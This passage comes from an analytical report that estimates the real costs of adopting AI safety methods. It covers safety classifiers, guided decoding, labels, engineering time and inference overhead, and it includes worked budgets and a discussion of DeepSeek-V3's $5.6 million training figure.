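| Research code, one answer at a time | 10.1 s | 100.1 s (9.9 times) | 10.15 s (+0.5%) |
| Idle server, ten answers together | 10.1 s | 10.1 s (no increase) | 10.15 s (+0.5%) |
| Busy server, 50 answers together | 0.3 s | 2.1 s (7 times) | 0.35 s (+17%) |

Best-of-ten looks nearly free on an idle server but costs seven times as much on a busy one. A classifier's relative overhead rises from half a percent on the idle server to 17 percent on the busy one, although the classifier takes no longer to run. This happens because batching makes generating text much cheaper but barely lowers the cost of reading it, which already keeps the chip busy, and a classifier mostly reads. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which covers a guardrail for production use, reading accounts for nearly all the delay because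 the classifier writes just one token. A paper that timed such a classifier next to an unbatched model could understate its share of a production bill by a factor of more than 30.

Slow research software can also make a method's added delay look proportionally smaller. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes moving a 13-billion-parameter model from a standard Hugging Face pipeline to vLLM on the same kind of chip. Throughput rose from 2.8 to 14.1 requests per second, and median delay fell from 1,420 to 310 milliseconds. A safety check that took a fixed 150 milliseconds would add 11 percent to the median delay before the move and 48 percent after it.

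*Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) timed several decoding methods on 20 prompts without vLLM, a fast inference engine, so that no method would benefit from better software. This is a reasonable way to rank methods, but the resulting ratios are a poor basis for a production budget.

### Decoding methods timed side by side

*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares its method, TMPC, with several others that steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it answers. The researchers timed one long answer with each method.

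| Method | Seconds per answer | Relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 8 | 1 |
| GenARM (on a faster chip) | 16 | 2 |
| RE-Control | 40 | 5 |
| TPO, two rounds | 90 | 11 |
| TMPC, three rounds | 108 | 14 |
| TPO, four rounds | 148 | 19 |
| ARGS | 363 | 45 |
| RAIN | 1,930 | 241 |

Simple counting gives a good estimate for TPO, which repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answers. Each round requires five calls to the language model, so two rounds should take about 10 times as long as an ordinary answer and four rounds about 20 times. The measured factors were 11 and 19. Counting underestimates the time for ARGS, which took 45 times as long instead of the 11 times calculated above. The researchers attribute the slowness to turning candidate answers into text and passing them to an external reward model.

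The comparison also shows why delay and memory should be reported together. GenARM needed too much memory for the chip that ran the other methods, so the team ran it on a more powerful H200. Its factor of 2 would have been worse on equal hardware. TPO with four rounds needed two chips to avoid running out of memory. An operator would have to pay for both, but the delay in seconds doesn't reflect the second chip.

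The 241-times slowdown for RAIN is hard to reconcile with the 3.8 to 4.4 times that *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) quotes from the original RAIN paper. RAIN searches through possible continuations and has the model judge them, so the computation it needs depends on how long the search may continue. The TMPC paper reports that RAIN used between 6,575 and 17,291 tokens on average in a translation task, depending on the search limits. Different limits alone would not explain a gap of more than fifty times, but differences in software and answer length could also contribute. Anyone planning to use RAIN would have to measure the slowdown again.

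*ALIGNBEAM* uses a small, safety-trained model to influence the first few tokens of an answer, then continues three versions and picks one. The paper compares most methods on the same chip with the same test software.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| ALIGNBEAM, one version | about 2 times |
| Fixed refusal phrase at the start of the answer | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
| Llama Guard classifier on answers | 3.9 to 5.5 times |
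| Llama Guard classifier on prompts | 4.1 to 6.0 times |
| ALIGNBEAM, three versions | 4.6 to 6.6 times |
| Proxy tuning (small models guide each word) | 4.9 to 5.4 times |

Some of these figures probably reflect the test software more than the methods. Inserting a fixed phrase should take almost no computing, yet it made answers at least 2.4 times slower. Checking a prompt with Llama Guard should take one quick pass. *RealGuard*'s 8-billion-parameter classifier took 68 milliseconds to give a label, 2 percent of the 3.3 seconds the plain model took here. For comparison, *ALIGNBEAM* ran Llama Guard in the same three-version setup as its own method.

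The timings also suggest that the software continued the three versions one after another. The continuation stage took about 11.7 seconds of a 16.9-second answer, or 69 percent, and was 3.5 times as long as a plain answer. A batched server with spare capacity could generate all three continuations in little more time than it takes to generate one.

### Safeguards in commercial use

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to read each prompt and another to read each answer. They estimated that this added 23.7 percent to the cost, a figure based on token prices that does not measure delay. To get it, they calculated what it would cost for the classifiers to read a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output.

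Readers can use those averages to recalculate the overhead for other kinds of traffic. Suppose the guarded model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the classifiers cost 80 cents per million read. The overhead is then 23.8 percent for the average exchange, almost exactly the published figure, but only 6.7 percent for a 200-token question with a 600-token answer. It is lower there because most of the cost comes from writing, which the classifiers don't do.

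Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare an updated version of that design with three successors.

| System | Computing (older design = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 |
| One larger classifier that reads answers together with their prompts | 150 |
| Small classifier screens everything, larger one reads about 10% | 27.8 |
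| Probe screens everything, larger classifier reads about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The two-stage formula applies to the third system. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one, so the total is $1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of using the large one for everything. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that total, which matches the figure the team reports. If a probe replaces the small classifier, the $1/3$ term falls almost to zero.

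The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses 29 times less computing than the older design and 43 times less than the most compute-intensive one. The paper describes the improvement as a fall from 23.7 percent of the guarded model's computing to about 1 percent, but the first figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. If a guarded model takes five times as much computing to run, the same classifier's percentage falls to a fifth. Comparing the classifier systems directly is therefore a better measure of progress.

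According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a model that reasons about the company's safety policies used up to 16 percent of total computing in some recent launches. If the service would have used the other 84 percent anyway, the overhead is up to 19 percent. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively heavy computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. To limit the burden, it screens content with small classifiers and sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background, which reduces users' wait but not the computing.

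### Is it reasonable to leave overhead out?

There appears to be no survey of how often papers on alignment methods report any inference overhead. The nearest evidence concerns whether papers name their serving engine, the software a reader must know to interpret a timing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey that found 9,018 machine learning papers whose authors ran language models on their own hardware. Among those that released no code, only about 36 percent named the serving engine. Even among 12 papers about serving systems, Agrawal and colleagues judged that only five adequately reported how delays varied between requests.

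Researchers have some good reasons not to report overhead. A timing depends on a chip and software that may be obsolete within a year or two. A team testing a new idea also has little reason to optimize it before knowing whether it works, and a slow first version can make a good method look impractical. Timings can also reflect engineering more than ideas. Agrawal and colleagues cite NanoFlow, a serving system with 1.91 times the throughput of its rival, whose central idea contributed only 16 percent when tested separately.

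The fall in Anthropic's overhead partly supports this case, since it soon dropped far below 23.7 percent. But most of the fall came from changing the method. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that updating the larger classifier, including improvements to how it ran, cut its cost threefold. The remaining factor of about 14 came mainly from sending less traffic to that classifier and screening with a probe. Faster chips alone would have helped much less, because they also speed up the guarded model and leave the ratio between the two costs roughly unchanged.

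The published figure was also useful until the overhead fell. A company choosing a safeguard in early 2025 had to accept the overhead of the version that existed. The 2026 team cites that overhead as one limit on deployment, and set out to reduce it. Some companies still can't benefit from the reduction, because a probe needs access to the guarded model's activations, which a customer who rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

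Cost figures stay useful longer if papers report quantities that don't depend on the chip: the number of answers generated, the number of passes through each extra model, the size of those models, and the average number of tokens read and written. A method that needs ten answers per question will still need ten on newer hardware. One timing on a batched engine, with the engine and load stated, would then show whether the software runs as fast as those counts suggest.

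## How far wrong is a production estimate based on the paper?

None of the studies discussed so far compares the cost stated in a paper with what adopters later paid. That comparison would need financial records from companies that adopted the method, which conference forms do not collect. The next best option is to add up the individual costs. Many of the values below are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

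### A worked estimate

Suppose a company runs a chat service on an open model with seven billion parameters and spends $100,000 a month serving it. It is considering a safety method whose paper, like the one on CS-RLHF, reports 240 A100 GPU-hours, or $480 at two dollars per GPU-hour. The company wants to know what the method would cost in its first year.

The price of a GPU-hour is the easiest value to check. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives a marketplace price of $1.38 for an A100 on 8 October 2026. AWS charged $2.21 to reserve an 80 GB A100, according to *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The $2 price used so far is therefore reasonable for the middle case.

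For tuning and repeat runs, the low case assumes the company mostly trusts the published settings. The middle case uses the fair comparison described earlier, in which the company tries ten settings each for the new method and its current one, stops most trials early, and trains the best setting for each method with five seeds. In the high case, it tries twenty settings per method at full length, then trains the best setting for each with 16 seeds. All three cases assume that a run of the current method also takes 240 GPU-hours.

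The label prices cover Lambert's range of $1 to $10. In the low case, the company reuses released training data and pays only for the 2,344 test verdicts that a comparison like the one for CS-RLHF would need. In the other two cases, it also collects 10,000 comparisons under its own rules, discards a quarter of the data and spends $8,000 on training annotators.

Engineers cost $100 an hour in every case. The low case assumes two weeks of one engineer's time. The middle case assumes three months, the time Schaeffer's labmate spent on min-p sampling, and the high case assumes two engineers for eight months. Overhead ranges from zero, for a method that only changes the model's weights, to the 23.7 percent that Anthropic estimated for its first classifiers.

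| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.38 | $2.00 | $2.21 |
| Tuning, in full runs | 2 | 10.2 | 40 |
| Repeat runs | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Judgments per training comparison | No new comparisons | 1 | 3 |
| Price per judgment | $1 | $3 | $10 |
| Engineer hours | 80 | 480 | 2,560 |
| Inference overhead | 0% | 5% | 23.7% |

With these values, the ledger for the first year is as follows.

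| Entry | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $330 | $480 | $530 |
| Development compute | $660 | $4,900 | $21,300 |
| Repeat runs | $330 | $4,300 | $16,500 |
| Labels | $2,340 | $55,000 | $431,000 |
| Engineer time | $8,000 | $48,000 | $256,000 |
| Inference overhead | $0 | $60,000 | $284,000 |
| **Total** | **$11,700** | **$173,000** | **$1,010,000** |
| **Total ÷ $480** | **24** | **360** | **2,100** |

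The low total assumes every entry is at its lowest value, and the high total assumes every entry is at its highest, so both are unlikely. But even the low total is 24 times the figure in the paper. A cautious manager who budgeted ten times the stated cost would set aside $4,800, which would not cover two weeks of an engineer's time.

In the middle case, computing costs $9,700 in total, less than 6 percent of the estimate. Overhead accounts for 35 percent, labels for 32 and engineer time for 28. These three entries also cause most of the uncertainty. If only labels vary from their low to their high value and everything else stays at its middle value, the estimate ranges from $120,000 to $549,000. The same test gives a range of $113,000 to $397,000 for overhead and $133,000 to $381,000 for engineer time. Varying tuning and repeat runs together gives a range of only $165,000 to $201,000, although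 the high case involves 72 training runs.

An error in the GPU price matters even less. If the company reserved newer H100 chips at $5.19 an hour, the higher of the two AWS prices, and gained no speed from them, its computing would cost $25,000, or 13 percent of the total.

### When computing does matter

The result would be different for a larger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for engineers, estimates the cost of RLHF for a model with 70 billion parameters from a single formula:

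$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step}}{3600} \times \text{GPUs} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The formula gives $9,600 for 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each on 64 A100s at $1.20 per GPU-hour. The guide reduces this to about $7,500 for "full RLHF alignment" by letting text generation and training overlap. The formula has no term for labels, engineers or a second run, so a practitioner who budgets with it will omit the same costs as the papers.

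If the company in the example paid $9,600 per run, the computing in the middle case, equivalent to about 20 runs, would cost $194,000. That would be more than half of the first year's total, with labels, engineers and overhead unchanged. If the final run were as large as the one for Olmo 3's bigger reasoning model, computing would cost far more than everything else in the middle case.

The guide also suggests ways to save money, such as renting spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at short notice, which is 50 to 70 percent cheaper, and debugging on an 8-billion-parameter model first, for about $200. These suggestions are sensible for the larger model, but for the company with the seven-billion-parameter model, halving the price of all its computing would save less than 3 percent of the middle total.

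### How the answer changes with traffic

The middle case has $113,000 of costs that do not depend on traffic. The next table adds a year of overhead to this amount for services of different sizes.

| Yearly serving bill | Total with 1% overhead | Total with 5% overhead | Total with 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $114,000 | $118,000 | $136,000 |
| $1.2 million | $125,000 | $173,000 | $397,000 |
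| $12 million | $233,000 | $713,000 | $2.96 million |
| $120 million | $1.31 million | $6.11 million | $28.6 million |

The choice of overhead figure hardly affects the total for the smallest service, where labels and engineers matter more. For the largest service, the cost of labels and engineers is negligible unless the overhead is very low. At 5 percent, overhead exceeds all the other costs combined once the yearly serving bill passes about $2.3 million.

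These totals range from about 240 to 59,000 times the stated $480, although the method, labels and engineering work are the same throughout. Even a carefully measured cost multiplier therefore cannot turn a paper's GPU-hours into a production budget. The adopter has to know the overhead and its own traffic.

Overhead also continues after the first year. If the company kept the method and model for three years at its original traffic, it would pay $180,000 for overhead, more than for everything else in the middle case.

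### How an omission can reverse a choice

An estimate can be far too low and still lead to the right choice, provided it is equally low for every method under consideration. The trouble starts when the omissions differ. Suppose method A costs $300,000 more to adopt than method B because it needs new labels and several months of engineering, but it adds nothing to the cost of an answer. Method B is a classifier that is quick to install and adds 5 percent to serving costs. If $C$ is the cost of adopting a method and $o$ is its overhead as a fraction of the serving bill, the two cost the same when the company has spent

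$$S^{*} = \frac{C_A - C_B}{o_B - o_A} = \frac{\$300{,}000}{0.05 - 0} = \$6 \text{ million}$$

on serving. Beyond that point, A is cheaper.

A company that spends $100,000 a month on serving would take five years to break even on A. It would probably have replaced its model by then, so B is the better choice. A company that spends $1 million a month would break even in six months, so A is the better choice if the two methods work equally well.

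Suppose that both papers are accurate but report only GPU-hours, 2,400 for A and 240 for B. Both companies would choose B, which is the wrong choice for the larger one. If the papers instead reported overhead but left out labels and engineering, both companies might choose A, and the smaller one would be wrong.

The threshold is also only as accurate as the overhead measurement. If B adds 2.5 percent on the company's own servers, the threshold doubles to $12 million, and at 10 percent it falls to $3 million. Batching can change a classifier's relative overhead by a factor of more than 30, so a company relying on a timing from research code might misjudge which side of the threshold it is on.

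### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

Readers can misunderstand a cost figure even when its source clearly states what it leaves out. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large open model in December 2024, it said clearly what its figure excluded, but many readers misunderstood the figure anyway.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour.

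| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek added that the total covered only the official training run. It excluded earlier research and ablation experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data.

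The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates the training compute at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, based on the size of the model and the amount of text, which is within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's count. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per hour.

Readers nevertheless took the $5.6 million as the cost of the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts it at one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither paper mentions the excluded research. The first implies that a comparable model cost about $280 million, almost three times the second paper's figure for GPT-4o. A gap that large suggests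 that the $280 million and $100 million figures cover different costs, and a reader cannot tell whether either includes experiments.

Some of the confusion may come from readers who know DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost only secondhand, and so have seen neither the table it comes from nor the exclusions. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which presents an automated way to test AI research assistants, includes an example in which a model checked a statement about this cost. The model correctly identified that the statement had the GPU-hours wrong by a factor of a thousand, but its output also described the $5.6 million as a community estimate that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper, although the paper gives it in a table.

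DeepSeek probably made the exclusion easier to overlook by stating it without a number, while the table has a figure labelled "Total" that readers can copy into a comparison. Even a rough range would have helped. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of research and development computing as final runs did at the companies that Denain and Wu examined, the computing behind the model cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is loose because a company's budget also covers other models.

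For alignment, the most misleading number in the table may be the $10,000 for post-training. A reader could easily conclude that turning a leading base model into a helpful and safe assistant costs $10,000. If Olmo 3's multiplier for post-training applied, the computing alone would have cost about $129,000, and neither figure includes labor.

The $5.6 million figure is about right for a team that wants to repeat the training run with DeepSeek's recipe, but far too low for a company that wants to develop a comparable model from scratch. A company that only wants to use DeepSeek-V3 can download it and pays none of this cost.

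### What adopters inherit

A paper can also make a method look more expensive than it will be for an adopter. If authors release a trained safety classifier that suits the adopter's needs, the adopter doesn't have to pay for training. A stated total can include the cost of training rival methods, as it did for the physics network *IADR*.

Pandit and colleagues had themselves adopted an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, and their work shows what a team can reuse. They kept Safe-RLHF's recipe for scoring helpfulness unchanged, didn't repeat the search for a suitable base model for it, and reused most of Safe-RLHF's reinforcement learning setup. Of the 3,680 examples in their own safety dataset, 550 came from Safe-RLHF's public data and 650 from existing language models, whose output people reviewed.

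The CS-RLHF team had to do new work where they disagreed with the earlier method. They thought its harm scorer reacted to alarming words instead of meaning, so they needed a new scorer, new labels and a comparison of two candidate base models for the scorer. An adopter of CS-RLHF would likewise have to pay for new labels only where its rules differed from the team's.

In the low case of the worked example, the adopter inherits nearly everything and has one-time costs of $11,700, about a tenth of those in the middle case. Inheritance doesn't reduce the cost of running the method, though. If the method adds 5 percent to serving costs, the company still pays $60,000 a year for overhead, or 84 percent of its first-year total.

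Inherited settings save less because the company still needs a few runs to check that they transfer. Inherited code can save months if it is complete and correct. Inherited labels can save the most money, since labels are the largest one-time cost in the middle and high cases.

Overhead may also be lower than the paper reports if somebody has since improved the method, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. If overhead in the middle case fell from 5 to 1 percent, the company would save $48,000 a year, five times the cost of all its computing.

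### Do falling prices shrink the bill?

A paper's cost figures go out of date quickly if prices are falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They base this on the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

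Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found much slower declines. Prices fell about 10 percent a year when Zhu followed each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do with software, and by about half each year when Zhu adjusted for the quality of the models on sale. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the quality-adjusted figure considerably.

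These estimates apply to different buyers. A company that always switches to the cheapest model that meets its needs can get roughly the fall in price that Roodman and Bye measured, while one that stays with the same model gets little of it. But a company that uses an alignment method has to pay for part of its adoption again when it moves to a cheaper model.

The price of a finished task also differs from the price of an answer. Zhu found that the buyer's cost per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models write so many more tokens. A reader commenting on the Epoch AI article, citing retries, checks and human approval, expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer.

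Even so, a rapid fall would change the choice between methods A and B. Suppose the larger company's serving bill starts at $12 million a year and its usage stays constant while prices fall continuously at a rate $k$. After $t$ years, it has spent

$$S(t) = \frac{\$12 \text{ million}}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

This total can never exceed $12 million divided by $k$. For a 13-fold yearly fall, $k$ is the natural logarithm of 13, or 2.56.

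| Yearly fall in serving prices | Most the company could ever spend | When A becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 6 months |
| 10% | $120 million | 6.2 months |
| About half | $16.4 million | 7.5 months |
| 4.7-fold | $7.8 million | 11.5 months |
| 13-fold | $4.7 million | Never |

If prices fall 13-fold, total spending never reaches the $6 million threshold, and the company should choose B. At the slower rates, A is still the better choice, and only the date when it becomes cheaper changes. Assuming constant usage favors B, since companies tend to use more of something as it gets cheaper. If usage doubled every year while prices halved, the bill would stay flat and A would again become cheaper after six months.

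GPU-hours have become more expensive even as AI prices have fallen. Amazon raised its prices for reserved GPUs by about 20 percent on 1 July 2026, the second increase of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). An earlier increase had raised the price of a machine with eight H200 chips from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Before its scheduled October update, AWS listed the same type of machine at $47.76 an hour, 38 percent above the original $34.61. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents for H100 chips rose 40 percent and attributes the rise to soaring demand for AI models.

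Answers can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because newer models and better software need less computing for the same result. An adopter might also save on training if a smaller new model can replace the one in the paper. But the same run on the same chips costs more. In the worked example, a 40 percent increase would add only about $3,900 to the middle total, but it would matter a great deal to a team training a model the size of Olmo 3.

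| Entry | Effect of inheriting settings, code and labels | Effect of falling AI prices |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | None, unless the authors release a trained model that suits | None for the same run; GPU rents have risen |
| Development compute | Smaller, if the settings transfer | None for the same runs |
| Repeat runs | None | None for the same runs |
| Labels | Much smaller, if the rules are the same | Smaller for labels from AI models, none for human ones |
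| Engineer time | Smaller, if the code works | Cheaper coding agents, but people must still check their work |
| Inference overhead | None, unless the released code is faster | Smaller in dollars, mainly for companies that switch models |

### Do large developers already allow for this?

Large developers may not take papers' cost figures at face value. The companies that Denain and Wu examined spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so their planners are unlikely to believe that a project costs only as much as one training run. They may treat a paper as a source of ideas and run their own pilots before committing money, though this is an assumption about their internal practice. If it is right, the missing costs mislead smaller companies, funders and policymakers much more than the leading laboratories.

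A pilot adds a little to the engineering and computing bills and eliminates none of the other costs, but it lets the company find out about a bad surprise before it has paid for everything else. In the worked example, one engineer could spend two weeks running the method once and timing it on the company's own servers, for about $8,500. Full adoption has one-time costs of $113,000 in the middle case. If the pilot could save that amount by revealing a reason to stop, such as an overhead of 24 percent instead of 5, it would be worth running whenever the chance of such a discovery was above about 8 percent.

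A pilot is clearly worth running for a developer with an annual serving bill of $120 million, since each percentage point of overhead costs $1.2 million a year. For a small company that could inherit nearly everything, the pilot would cost almost three-quarters as much as the whole adoption, so the company might as well adopt the method and measure the overhead afterwards.
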